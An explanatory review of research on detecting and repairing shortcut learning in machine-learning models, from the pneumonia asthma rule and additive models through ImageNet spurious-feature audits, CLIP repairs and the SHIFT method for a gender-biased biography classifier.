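*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project that compared methods for predicting whether a patient with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A less accurate method produced readable if-then rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

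Pneumonia patients with a history of asthma really did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would send these patients home, without the care that had kept them alive. Asthma is an unusual shortcut because it predicts survival correctly until somebody acts on the prediction. Testing the model at a second hospital would probably not have exposed the shortcut, since doctors there would also have treated asthma patients aggressively.

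The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew of several ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried about what else the networks might have learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also survive more often because they get more care. They chose logistic regression instead. It too had learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could set the weight on asthma to zero or a positive number.

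So the team found the shortcut by reading one model and inferred that another had it. They could have checked the networks without looking inside, by changing the asthma entry in patients' records from "no" to "yes" and comparing the predictions. One of the project's datasets has only 46 inputs, so they could have varied each in turn. The asthma rule is therefore weak evidence that inspection reveals problems testing can't, although a readable model did reveal this one first.

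### Reading and editing an additive model

Caruana and colleagues returned to that dataset, which covers 14,199 patients, with a generalized additive model with pairwise terms (GA2M). It predicts the probability of death p from

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

where β₀ is a baseline, f_j is a curve for input j, and f_ij is a surface for a selected pair of inputs. Logistic regression is the special case with straight lines for curves and no pairs. Training first fits the single curves, then ranks all pairs by how well they explain the remaining error. The pneumonia model kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, for a total of 56 terms.

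Each single-input term is a graph, with the input on the horizontal axis and its contribution to the risk score on the vertical axis. Zero is the average contribution. The curve for age stays at about −0.27 until 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. Each term for a pair of inputs is a coloured map. The scores are log odds, so a fever that adds one point raises a 10% risk of death to about 23%, if everything else stays the same.

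Asthma is a yes-or-no input, so its graph has two values, and the one for patients with asthma is below zero. A clinician can set the whole term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk, without changing the other terms. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining would be less predictable because the other terms would shift. For instance, the terms for wheezing or chronic lung disease might absorb part of the asthma effect.

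The asthma pattern was already known by 2015, but the graphs also showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowering the predicted risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause and recommended investigating further before removing these terms. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana wrote that he believed the old neural network had learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. The team had not noticed them in the 1990s because the rule-based method produced no rules about those conditions.

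The additive model was also accurate. The table gives its AUC for pneumonia deaths and for a second task, predicting which patients will return to hospital within 30 days:

| Model | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, no pairs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs (GA2M) | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
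| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

Random forests and boosted trees combine many decision trees and are hard to read, but they had almost no advantage here. The table omits neural networks, which Caruana and colleagues estimated to be about 0.02 ahead of logistic regression on this pneumonia dataset. That would put them roughly level with the GA2M. Logistic regression was also at a disadvantage because it used age bands and other categories that doctors had defined by hand. When the GA2M used the same categories, its 0.014 lead shrank by about 0.01.

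A doctor can look through 56 graphs, but the readmission model has 4,456 terms, so a harmful one could easily be missed. Caruana and colleagues showed the six largest contributions to risk for each of three patients and didn't try to examine every term.

### Did the edit help patients?

Caruana and colleagues report no results for an edited model, on either test data or patients, so the benefit of removing the asthma rule is unmeasured. The historical records can't be used to measure it, because the asthma patients in them survived more often than other pneumonia patients. On those records, a model that ignores asthma should do slightly worse, if anything. Researchers would need data on patients with asthma and pneumonia who had not received the extra care, and withholding care to create such data would be unethical.

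Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built GAM Changer, an editor for additive models, and used it with a physician to edit the pneumonia model. They set the asthma effect to zero, which gives asthma patients an average risk, though they acknowledge that the true risk may be higher. They also removed a sudden drop in risk above the age of 100. On a sample of 5,000 training patients, the age edit lowered accuracy by 0.0004, or two patients, which suggests that the edit does little harm but doesn't show that it helps.

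The same group edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, removing oddities such as dips in predicted risk at high temperatures. Wang and colleagues planned to adapt this model for a large hospital and monitor it there, and they say that editing has to be judged by how a model performs in its intended use. Their closest evidence of this kind is a remark by one of seven data scientists who tried the editor, who said that smoothing small bumps and making curves rise or fall steadily had improved accuracy in deployment.

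The data scientists also disagreed about which patterns were faults and what to edit. All seven could see from the curve that a loan repayment model predicted a lower chance of repayment for applicants with almost no debt. Five found this plausible, since such people may have little experience with credit. Two of those five removed the pattern anyway, one of them because they thought a model should not penalize people for having no debt.

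### A sparse final layer for a deep network

Additive models need inputs that mean something on their own, such as age. A doctor would learn nothing about an X-ray from a curve for the brightness of one pixel. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) therefore left most of an image network unchanged and made only its final layer readable.

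The final layer of a standard image network computes each class score as a weighted sum of internal features. In ResNet-50, the network they used, each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes draws on 2,048 features. Wong and colleagues kept the features fixed and fitted new weights β with a method called the elastic net. For a numerical target y, it solves

$$\min_{\beta,\beta_0}\ \frac{1}{2N}\lVert X\beta+\beta_0-y\rVert_2^2+\lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1\right]$$

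where each row of X holds the feature activations for one of the N images. The last term penalises the absolute size of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. The squared term stops the method from choosing arbitrarily between similar features. Wong and colleagues fitted layers for a range of λ and kept the sparsest one whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best.

| Task | Accuracy, original layer | Accuracy, sparse layer |
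|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.03% | 72.24% |
| Ten kinds of scene (Places-10) | 83.30% | 77.40% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 91.51% | 90.37% |
| Toxic comments | 83.33% | 82.47% |
| Insults | 72.72% | 77.14% |

On ImageNet, the sparse layer used only 20 to 30 features per class and lost 1.8 percentage points of accuracy. Reading only the largest weights of the original layer would have missed much of what the network relied on. The original network was 58.46% accurate with only the ten largest weights per class, and still 55.22% accurate with only the others. With the sparse layer, it was 69.78% accurate with only the ten largest and 10.84% with only the others, so the top ten features account for most of its accuracy.

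To test whether people understood the sparse layer better, Wong and colleagues showed online workers five features of an unnamed class and asked which of three images the model would score highest for that class. The workers chose correctly 63% of the time for the sparse layer and 36% for the original, compared with 33% expected from guessing. For this experiment they used a network trained to resist small perturbations, because its features are easier to visualise. Its sparse version was only 57.65% accurate on ImageNet and used about 39 features per class, so the result may not carry over to the standard network.

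### What annotators found

In a separate study of the standard network, workers saw images from two classes that strongly activated the same feature. They described any pattern the images shared and decided whether it belonged to the objects or their surroundings. With the sparse layer, they identified a pattern in 20% more cases than with the original, and a smaller fraction of the patterns were spurious. The patterns were most often colours and shapes, but some were shortcuts, such as a chain-link fence for "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel".

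Wong and colleagues confirmed these shortcuts by editing images. When they added a fence or water, the network with the sparse layer classified the image as "ballplayer" or "snorkel", and sometimes the original network did too. They also found that setting one feature to zero, chosen separately for each image, would correct more than 30% of the sparse network's mistakes. Because they chose each feature knowing that the answer was wrong, this isn't a 30% reduction in errors. Removing the same feature for every image could cause new mistakes. They suggested adding training images without the misleading cue, but did not report a repaired ImageNet model.

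Their most useful finding was that other researchers' earlier fix had reversed a model's bias. Toxic-BERT, a language model that flags toxic comments, had treated mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity, and a second version, Debiased-BERT, was meant to correct this. Wong and colleagues gave Debiased-BERT a sparse final layer and looked at the words that activated its features. Identity words made up 43% of the words shown for features that detect non-toxic comments, which means the model was now counting them in a comment's favour.

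They tested this by adding "christianity" to comments that the sparse model had correctly flagged as toxic, and the model then classified 74.4% of them as non-toxic. With the original final layer, the figure was 62.2%, so the fault wasn't just a product of the new layer. The size of the effect is less clear. In the three examples they print, the score fell from 0.51 or 0.52 to between 0.45 and 0.49, just below the 0.5 threshold. A tester could also have found the fault by adding identity words to toxic comments, though the known problem was that such words raised the toxicity score.

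### What readability costs

A GA2M is readable from input to output, so an edit has a known effect on every prediction. With a sparse final layer, people can read the weights exactly but have to infer what each feature means from examples. If a feature responds to both fences and baseball bats, switching it off removes evidence of both. But a sparse final layer works on images and text, where additive models of the raw inputs are of little use.

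The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. An additive model with pairwise terms can't represent an effect that depends on three or more inputs together. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) argues that additive models perform worse on data dominated by such complex interactions, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) supports the objection more directly. Its neural network for tabular data, which uses a sparse autoencoder to make its features readable, beat standard interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested. That also suggests that developers can recover some legibility afterwards without losing much accuracy.

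The broadest evidence on the other side comes from *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025), a review of 143 papers that compared the two kinds of model on 430 datasets. It found no consistent winner. Neural networks tended to do better with more data and more inputs, but their lead had narrowed over time. However, boosted trees usually beat neural networks on tabular data, so they would be a harder comparison for additive models.

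*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) compared a new additive model with others, including boosted trees, on 300 datasets. The new model ranked 11th of 29 at predicting numbers and 7th of 32 at classification, a modest loss of accuracy. It is also much harder to read than the pneumonia model, because it starts with a term for every pair of inputs instead of choosing ten.

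They also compared it with LightGBM, a popular boosted-tree method, on test data from regions of the input space that they had removed from the training data. The additive model's performance dropped less on 18 of 22 datasets. But they deliberately excluded shifts in which a misleading correlation stops holding. The result therefore doesn't show that additive models resist shortcuts, and the asthma rule is a shortcut that one of them learned.

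How much accuracy models lose by being readable also depends on what counts as readable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces popular GA2M methods learn are often too irregular for people to interpret or check against what they know. Koike restricted each surface to a simple bell shape and tested the resulting model on six datasets. It was about as accurate as additive models without pairwise interactions and nearly as accurate as ordinary GA2Ms.

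## Audits of large image datasets and pretrained vision models

An audit applies one procedure to many classes and counts the shortcuts it finds. Case reports can't show how common shortcuts are, because researchers mostly write up the striking ones. Two large audits of ImageNet examined the features in a network's last internal layer, as Wong and colleagues did with their sparse layers, and asked people what each feature responded to. Other researchers have audited pretrained networks. Developers build on these networks, so one shortcut can spread to many products.

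### Object or surroundings?

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, call a visual feature core if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it merely tends to appear with it, like fingers in pictures of the class "band aid". They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small perturbations, for the same reason as Wong and colleagues. Its 2,048 features were too many to inspect for every class, so they ranked them by importance:

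$$IV_{ij}=w_{ij}\,\bar r_j(i)$$

Here w_ij is the weight of feature j for class i, and r̄_j(i) is the feature's mean activation over the training images that the network assigns to class i. Their product is the feature's average contribution to the class score. An earlier method ranked features by how well they predicted the network's mistakes, so it would miss a shortcut that works on every available image.

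Five crowd workers judged whether each of the top five features per class belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority vote decided the label. For each feature, they saw the images that activated it most, heatmaps, and copies of the images altered to activate it more strongly. The altered copies helped when a heatmap covered two things. For example, one heatmap highlighted both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the feature responded to the wires.

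The study covered five features for each of 232 classes, or 1,160 in total. Workers judged 160 of them spurious, and 93 classes (40%) had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious. Singla and Feizi had picked the classes on which several networks were most or least accurate, so the 40% is not an estimate for all of ImageNet. It may also be too low for the classes they studied, since workers found more spurious features at ranks four and five than higher up the list.

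To find out how much networks depend on these features, they took the 65 training images per class that activated each feature most and added noise where the feature responds:

$$x'=x+\sigma\,(z\odot m)$$

where z is random noise, m is the heatmap on a scale from 0 to 1, and σ sets the strength. A standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of its drake images correctly. Weak noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 points, while the same noise on core regions such as the bird's head lowered it by at most 4.6.

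In 34 of the 93 classes, adding noise to some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than adding noise to some core feature. This criterion is lenient because it can compare the most important spurious feature with the least important core one. Averaged over classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions. Noise also adds a texture that the photographs didn't have, so some of the loss may come from that texture rather than from hiding features such as water.

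### Features that are enough on their own

A network isn't necessarily at fault for using context, such as water, as one clue among several, since people do this too. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) therefore count a spurious feature as harmful only if it can trigger the class when the object is absent. For example, several ImageNet networks classify a bird feeder with no bird as a hummingbird. A harmful feature can also cause networks to misclassify images of another class. Jets of water are more common in pictures of fireboats than of fountains, so networks classify many fountains as fireboats.

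Singla and Feizi had examined single units, which often respond to several different things. Neuhaus and colleagues looked for combinations of units instead. For class k, they multiplied each activation by its weight, which gives a list ψ_k(x) of 2,048 contributions to the class score. Principal component analysis then finds the directions v_l along which these lists differ most between training images of the class. The contribution of component l to the score is

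$$\alpha_l(x)=s_l\;v_l^{\top}\big(\psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k\big)$$

where ψ̄_k is the mean list for the class and s_l is the sum of the entries of v_l. The class score equals the sum of all the α_l plus a constant. Because the components describe differences between images, they tend to pick out subsets, such as the 15% of hummingbird pictures in which a feeder is visible.

For each of the 128 components with the most variance, the researchers started from a plain grey image and changed the pixels to increase α_l. For each class, they kept the ten components whose images the network assigned to that class most confidently. If a generated image shows a feeder but no bird, and the network still classifies it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feature is probably harmful. One researcher checked the ten components of every class, along with five training images and heatmaps for each. This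 took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000. A second person reviewed the 337 components the first had marked, which left 322 harmful features in 233 classes.

They then looked for real photographs that showed a feature without its object. For each of 100 features, all from different classes, they ranked images from OpenImages, a collection of 9 million photographs, by α_l and picked 75 that two people agreed met this criterion. The resulting test set, Spurious ImageNet, includes graffiti without freight cars and eucalyptus without koalas. Some of the feeder pictures they found showed bees on the feeder, and the networks still classified these as "hummingbird", even though "bee" is an ImageNet class.

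### A repair without retraining

The repair, SpuFix, subtracts whatever the harmful components add to the class score:

$$f_k^{\text{fix}}(x)=f_k(x)-\sum_{l\in S_k}\max\{\alpha_l(x),0\}$$

where S_k is the set of harmful components for class k. To transfer the repair to another network, Neuhaus and colleagues search that network's last layer for the direction that varies most closely with α_l over the training images. Nobody has to label anything again.

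They measured the effect with an AUC for each class, which is the chance that a real test image of the class gets a higher class probability than an image with only the cue. The table gives the mean over 100 classes:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy, before → after | AUC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 used for the search | 57.4% → 56.8% | 0.630 → 0.763 |
| ResNet-101 | 82.8% → 82.8% | 0.748 → 0.795 |
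| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% → 84.8% | 0.803 → 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% → 87.1% | 0.882 → 0.907 |
| ViT-B | 81.1% → 81.1% | 0.850 → 0.859 |
| ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 86.0% → 85.9% | 0.917 → 0.925 |
| EVA-G, pretrained on larger datasets | 89.8% → 89.8% | 0.919 → 0.925 |

The repair helped most on the network in which the researchers had found the components. On the other networks in the table, it gained between 0.006 and 0.047 with almost no loss of accuracy, although two ResNet-50 versions pretrained on large photo collections lost 0.4 points. Neuhaus and colleagues consider part of the 0.6-point loss in the first row a good sign, because for classes such as "puck" and "balance beam" the object is often missing from the cropped test image, so the network could only have got the answer from the surroundings.

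Pretraining on more data helped more than SpuFix did. Pretraining ViT-B on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of the dataset with separate classes for bird feeders, eucalyptus and flags, raised the AUC by 0.067, while SpuFix raised it by 0.009. Pretraining takes far more compute, but developers often do it anyway to improve accuracy, and applying SpuFix to the pretrained model still added 0.008.

This comes closer to a complete case than anything in the earlier sections. The researchers found cues such as the feeder by inspection, removed them from the network's calculation, and measured a gain on unaltered photographs where the shortcut fails. It is less clear how much inspection improved on testing. Using only the network's outputs, a tester with a large photo collection could list the images it most confidently classifies as hummingbirds and look for ones without a bird. Real hummingbirds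 would fill much of that list, whereas sorting by α_l brings the feeders to the top. Inspection therefore probably saved time, but Neuhaus and colleagues didn't run the output-only search for comparison.

### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Developers often start from a pretrained encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called a representation, and train a small classifier on top. Many encoders learn without class labels. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to give similar representations to different crops of the same picture. If an encoder relies on a shortcut, every classifier built on it may do the same.

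These encoders have no class score for a heatmap to explain. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, instead explained why an encoder represents two images as similar. They used BiLRP, an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation that divides the similarity score s among pairs of features, one from each image:

$$s(x,x')=\sum_{i,i'}R_{ii'}$$

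A large R_ii' means that feature i of the first image and feature i' of the second jointly make the images similar.

They first examined PubMedCLIP, an encoder for medical images. To imitate conditions early in the pandemic, they combined 2,597 older X-rays from the NIH with 535 from a COVID-19 collection on GitHub and trained a classifier on the encoder's output. Its accuracy, averaged over the positive and negative classes, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly but flagged 40% of the negative GitHub images as positive. Its class-averaged accuracy on the GitHub images was 75.2%, which implies that it detected about 90% of the positives. BiLRP showed that the encoder represented pairs of positive X-rays as similar because both had text printed on them.

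Splitting the results by source exposed the false alarms without inspecting the model, but it required a record of where each image came from. BiLRP didn't require that record and also suggested a cause for the false alarms.

Kauffmann and colleagues then built classifiers for eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish on general-purpose encoders. They tested these on the original ImageNet images and on images where the cue no longer predicts the class:

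| Encoder and task | Cue found with BiLRP | Original images | Cue no longer predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trucks | Logo in the corner | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR, fish | People in the picture | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins, fish | People in the picture | 83.1% | 75.6% |

For the trucks, they pasted the logo onto every image. This logo appears to be the garbage-truck watermark that Anders and colleagues had found with SpRAy. The watermark had barely harmed the performance of the network Anders and colleagues tested. For the fish, they kept only images with people and rebalanced the classes. Fish may be harder to recognise in such pictures for other reasons, but an ordinary supervised network was generally more stable across the same changes.

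SimCLR and Barlow Twins used the truck and not the logo, which suggests that the shortcuts depend on the training method as well as the data. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute CLIP's use of text and faces to their value for matching images with captions. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are instead trained to match crops of the same image. Two crops of a photograph of an angler are easy to match by the person in the middle, so this training does little to make the models learn about the fish, even with more pictures of anglers.

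The study also covers factory inspection, where a model has to detect defects after seeing only flawless products. One simple model scores an image x by its distance to the nearest flawless images u_j:

$$f(x)=\operatorname{softmin}_j\,\lVert x-u_j\rVert^2$$

where softmin is a smooth version of the minimum. It achieved F1 scores above 0.9 on five kinds of product. Attribution by pixel mostly highlighted the defects, but also some of the background. When the researchers broke the scores down by spatial frequency as well, the background's share came mainly from the finest detail. They therefore changed the software that shrinks the images to a version that smooths them first. This improves the images, but it lowered the F1 score from 0.92 to 0.80 and raised the share of missed defects from 4% to 26%. As with the aeroplane padding, anyone could have run this test in minutes without looking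 inside the model, if they had thought of it.

To repair CLIP, Kauffmann and colleagues removed the feature maps in an early layer that responded most strongly to text. They did not change the classifiers built on top of CLIP, whereas earlier repairs had targeted the individual task. They chose to repair the encoder because this benefits every model built on it, according to *Smart Hans effect*, heise's news report on the version of their paper published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The repair also affects every model that needs the removed features, such as one that reads shop signs.

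### Switching off features in CLIP

Removing a whole feature map is crude if the map responds to other things too. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, split CLIP's activations into narrower parts first. Their sparse autoencoders turn the 768 activations at each layer into 49,152 features. They then switch off every feature j in a layer that is, on average, more active on images with the cue than on images without it:

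$$\mathbb E_{\text{cue}}[h_j]>\mathbb E_{\text{no cue}}[h_j]+\tau$$

The rule needs images labelled for the cue, so in this study the autoencoder helped repair known shortcuts but didn't reveal any new ones.

The researchers tested it on Waterbirds and on CelebA, this time with gender as the label and blond hair as the cue. They chose the threshold τ on validation images in two ways. The strict setting had to be best for both overall and worst-group accuracy. The relaxed setting put the worst group first and let accuracy in the other groups drop by up to 4%. The table shows their best test results:

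| | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, unchanged | 92.78% | 77.78% |
| CelebA, strict | 93.61% | 81.11% |
| CelebA, relaxed | 94.72% | 86.67% |
| Waterbirds, unchanged | 68.81% | 22.43% |
| Waterbirds, strict | 68.99% | 24.61% |
| Waterbirds, relaxed | 70.07% | 36.60% |

Joseph and colleagues don't list the accuracy of each group, but their percentages for CelebA allow an estimate of the losses. The percentages fit a test set of 720 images with 180 in the worst group. If those sizes are right, the relaxed setting corrected at least 16 images in the worst group, but the total number of correct images rose by only 14, so the other three groups together lost at least two of their 540 images. That loss is small, though the strict setting's gain was only about six images.

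On Waterbirds, even the relaxed result is worse than random guessing between two classes. CLIP's starting score was low because it had no training on this task and only compared each image with short text descriptions.

The table probably overstates what a developer could expect. Joseph and colleagues report results for 58 combinations of layer and autoencoder on CelebA and 36 on Waterbirds, and the best ones can be identified only from the test results. With the relaxed setting, one Waterbirds combination lowered worst-group accuracy to 19.16%. The choice of features still mattered. Switching off random features changed almost nothing, and switching off CLIP's own units raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA to at most 80.56% and had no effect on Waterbirds.

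The gains were larger against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on a picture. CLIP may classify a photograph of something else as a tiger if it has "tiger" written on it. The researchers selected 495 features using images with such words added and switched them off. This cost 0.7 points of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. The table compares it with Defense-Prefix, a method by other researchers that adds a learned token to CLIP's text input and leaves the vision network alone:

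| Accuracy on attacked images | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Features switched off | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Defense-Prefix, which doesn't require inspecting the vision network's features, does slightly better on two of the three test sets than the method that does. Combining the two methods gives a clear improvement only on the third.

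### Traces of the camera

Printed words and logos are visible once someone points them out. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied cues that people can hardly see: the traces that cameras and image-processing software leave in the pixels. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had shown that vision encoders carry such traces. The table shows how well a linear probe could read them from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, before and after two repairs:

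| Property | Guessing among equal classes | Ordinary training | Both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression (6 levels) | 16.7% | 37.3% | 24.7% |
| Resizing (3 levels) | 33.3% | 63.4% | 46.9% |
| Camera make (9) | 11.1% | 23.8% | 18.9% |
| Aperture (17) | 5.9% | 11.9% | 10.5% |

To test whether the traces affect the answers, the researchers also classified each test image by its most similar training images. They recompressed the training images so that either the correct class or all other classes matched the test image's compression. Accuracy differed by 2.7 points between the two set-ups, and by 4.2 points when they varied resizing instead. The network relies mostly on content, but the traces change some of its answers.

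Stojnić and colleagues argue that encoders learn the traces because the traces correlate with what the picture shows. In LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. To test this, they recompressed ImageNet with 22 settings and varied how often an image's setting matched its class. As matches became more frequent, the networks encoded more information about the compression, relied on it more and did worse on the original test images. Weak correlations caused no noticeable loss of accuracy, and the natural correlation in ImageNet is weak.

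One fix randomly blurs training images, shifts their colours and turns some grey. The other adds a linear layer to the trained encoder and trains that layer to defeat a classifier that predicts the compression level. Together they reduced the effect of compression from 2.7 points to 0.3, but overall accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.5%. The linear layer also weakened traces of the camera make, although its training involved only compression.

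The first repair raised networks' accuracy on unusual images, from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches and from 34.5% to 37.7% on a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. However, training on grey images could help with sketches even if camera traces don't matter. The linear layer is better evidence that they do, because it involves no altered colours. It improved many encoders on unusual images, especially those most sensitive to the traces, but sometimes made less sensitive ones such as DINOv2 worse.

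Models built on these encoders start with features that help to tell devices apart. If one clinic uses a different camera and also sees sicker patients, a classifier for its images can use the camera as a shortcut from the start. A heatmap is unlikely to reveal this, as with sharpness in X-rays. Stojnić and colleagues do not establish how much the traces affect models built on these encoders. Removing the traces also has a drawback, because the networks most sensitive to them were better at detecting AI-generated images.

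### From counting cues to measuring harm

Neuhaus and colleagues report that Singla and Feizi's search, extended to all of ImageNet, found 630 spurious features in 357 classes, while their own stricter search found 322 in 233. Neither list is complete. Singla and Feizi had reported no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including "hummingbird". Their search caught the other 54%, and dividing 357 by that rate gives a rough estimate of 660 affected classes. The true number could be much higher or lower, because the 100 classes aren't a random sample of affected classes and the two searches define spurious features differently. Hundreds of the 1,000 classes almost certainly have a spurious cue that networks use.

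It is hard to tell from these test sets how much harm the cues do. Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph for their test set only if at least two of four networks assigned it to the wrong class, so the set can't show how often networks fail on bird feeders in general. The ordinary test set provides little evidence either, because SpuFix left most networks' accuracy on it unchanged. The harm also depends on where people use the model. A wildlife camera aimed at a garden feeder would record the feeder without a bird for most of the day, while an app that sorts holiday photographs might rarely receive such an image.

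## Language models: finding and switching off the features behind a shortcut

Developers often build a text classifier by training a small classifier on a language model's activations. Like classifiers built on CLIP, it can learn a shortcut. Several research groups have used the language model's internal features to find and remove these shortcuts.

### A job classifier that had learned gender

SHIFT (spurious human-interpretable feature trimming) is the best-known method of this kind. Marks, Rager and colleagues tested it in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) on Bias in Bios, a set of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Like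 the early COVID-19 datasets, the training data had no minority groups, in this case female professors and male nurses, that a developer could give more weight.

The first step is to find the features that matter to the classifier. Marks and colleagues had trained sparse autoencoders on the activations in every layer. For each feature, they estimated how much the classifier's error m would change if they switched the feature off:

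$$\mathrm{IE}_k=m(x\mid h_k=0)-m(x)\;\approx\;-\,h_k\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial h_k}$$

Here h_k is the feature's activation, and m is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct profession. The approximation on the right is gradient-times-input with the sign reversed, applied to internal features instead of pixels. A single gradient underestimates the effect in the earliest layers, so they used gradients at ten points between the feature's actual value and zero. They summed each feature's effects over all the words in a biography, averaged the sums over biographies, and kept the 67 features with the largest effects.

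The second step is to work out what those features represent. For each one, the researchers looked at the passages from a general text collection that activated it most and the words whose probability changed most when they switched it off. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to the profession, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women.

The third step sets these 55 features to zero. The autoencoders miss between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations. Marks and colleagues add the missing part back so that switching off a feature does not also introduce reconstruction errors, but any information about gender in that part stays in the model. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) applies the same analysis to a Bias in Bios classifier with two autoencoders, and with both, some of the missing part affects the classifier's answers.

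An optional fourth step trains the classifier further on the same biased biographies while the 55 features stay off. The table gives the results on a balanced set, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column is the share of answers that match the person's gender (professor for a man, nurse for a woman), which would be 50% for a perfect classifier:

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
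|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features off (SHIFT) | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features off, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 single units off, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

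Because the four groups are the same size, the first two columns are enough to calculate accuracy separately for people who fit the pattern in the training data and people who don't. The original classifier correctly classified about 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but only 24% or 25% of the female professors and male nurses. SHIFT changed these figures to about 92% and 84%, and retraining changed them to 95% and 91%. An internal test would contain only male professors and female nurses, so SHIFT would appear to lower accuracy by about seven points.

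The concept bottleneck in the table is a rival method whose classifier receives only the similarity between a text's activations and a list of named concepts. The two rows with gender labels use the balanced set's labels to choose which features or units to remove. Having a person read the features and choose worked as well on average as this automatic choice, and much better in the worst group. Reading single units instead of autoencoder features didn't work, because almost none of the units were interpretable.

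Training on balanced biographies gave about the same accuracy as SHIFT with retraining, without anyone having to inspect features. SHIFT needed no biographies of male nurses or female professors, which is an advantage when such examples don't exist or cost a lot to collect. A developer who can get them has little reason to inspect features.

The experiment is weaker evidence that people can discover a shortcut this way. Marks and colleagues had already chosen gender as the shortcut when they judged the features themselves, although they emphasise that SHIFT doesn't require knowing the shortcut in advance. Gender is also an easy cue to suspect, and a tester could check for it by swapping the pronouns in a few biographies and seeing whether the model's answers change. A developer could then remove names and gendered words before training, but the main comparison doesn't include that fix.

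### The spurious correlation removal score

SHIFT also gave researchers a way to compare sparse autoencoders. If an autoencoder separates gender cleanly from profession, switching off a few of its features should help the biased classifier a great deal. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated the procedure and defined the score

$$S=\frac{A_{\text{abl}}-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{base}}}$$

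where A_base is the accuracy of the biased classifier, A_abl is its accuracy after the features are off, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept.

Suppose a biased classifier has 60% accuracy on balanced biographies and one trained on balanced data has 90%. If switching off 20 features raises the biased classifier to 72%, the score is the 12-point gain divided by the 30-point gap, or 0.4. A score of 1 would mean switching off features worked as well as training on balanced data, and a negative score would mean it lowered accuracy. The score is unstable when the gap is small. If the balanced-data classifier reached only 64%, a two-point gain would score 0.5. The real SHIFT experiment scores 0.86 before retraining and 1.00 after it.

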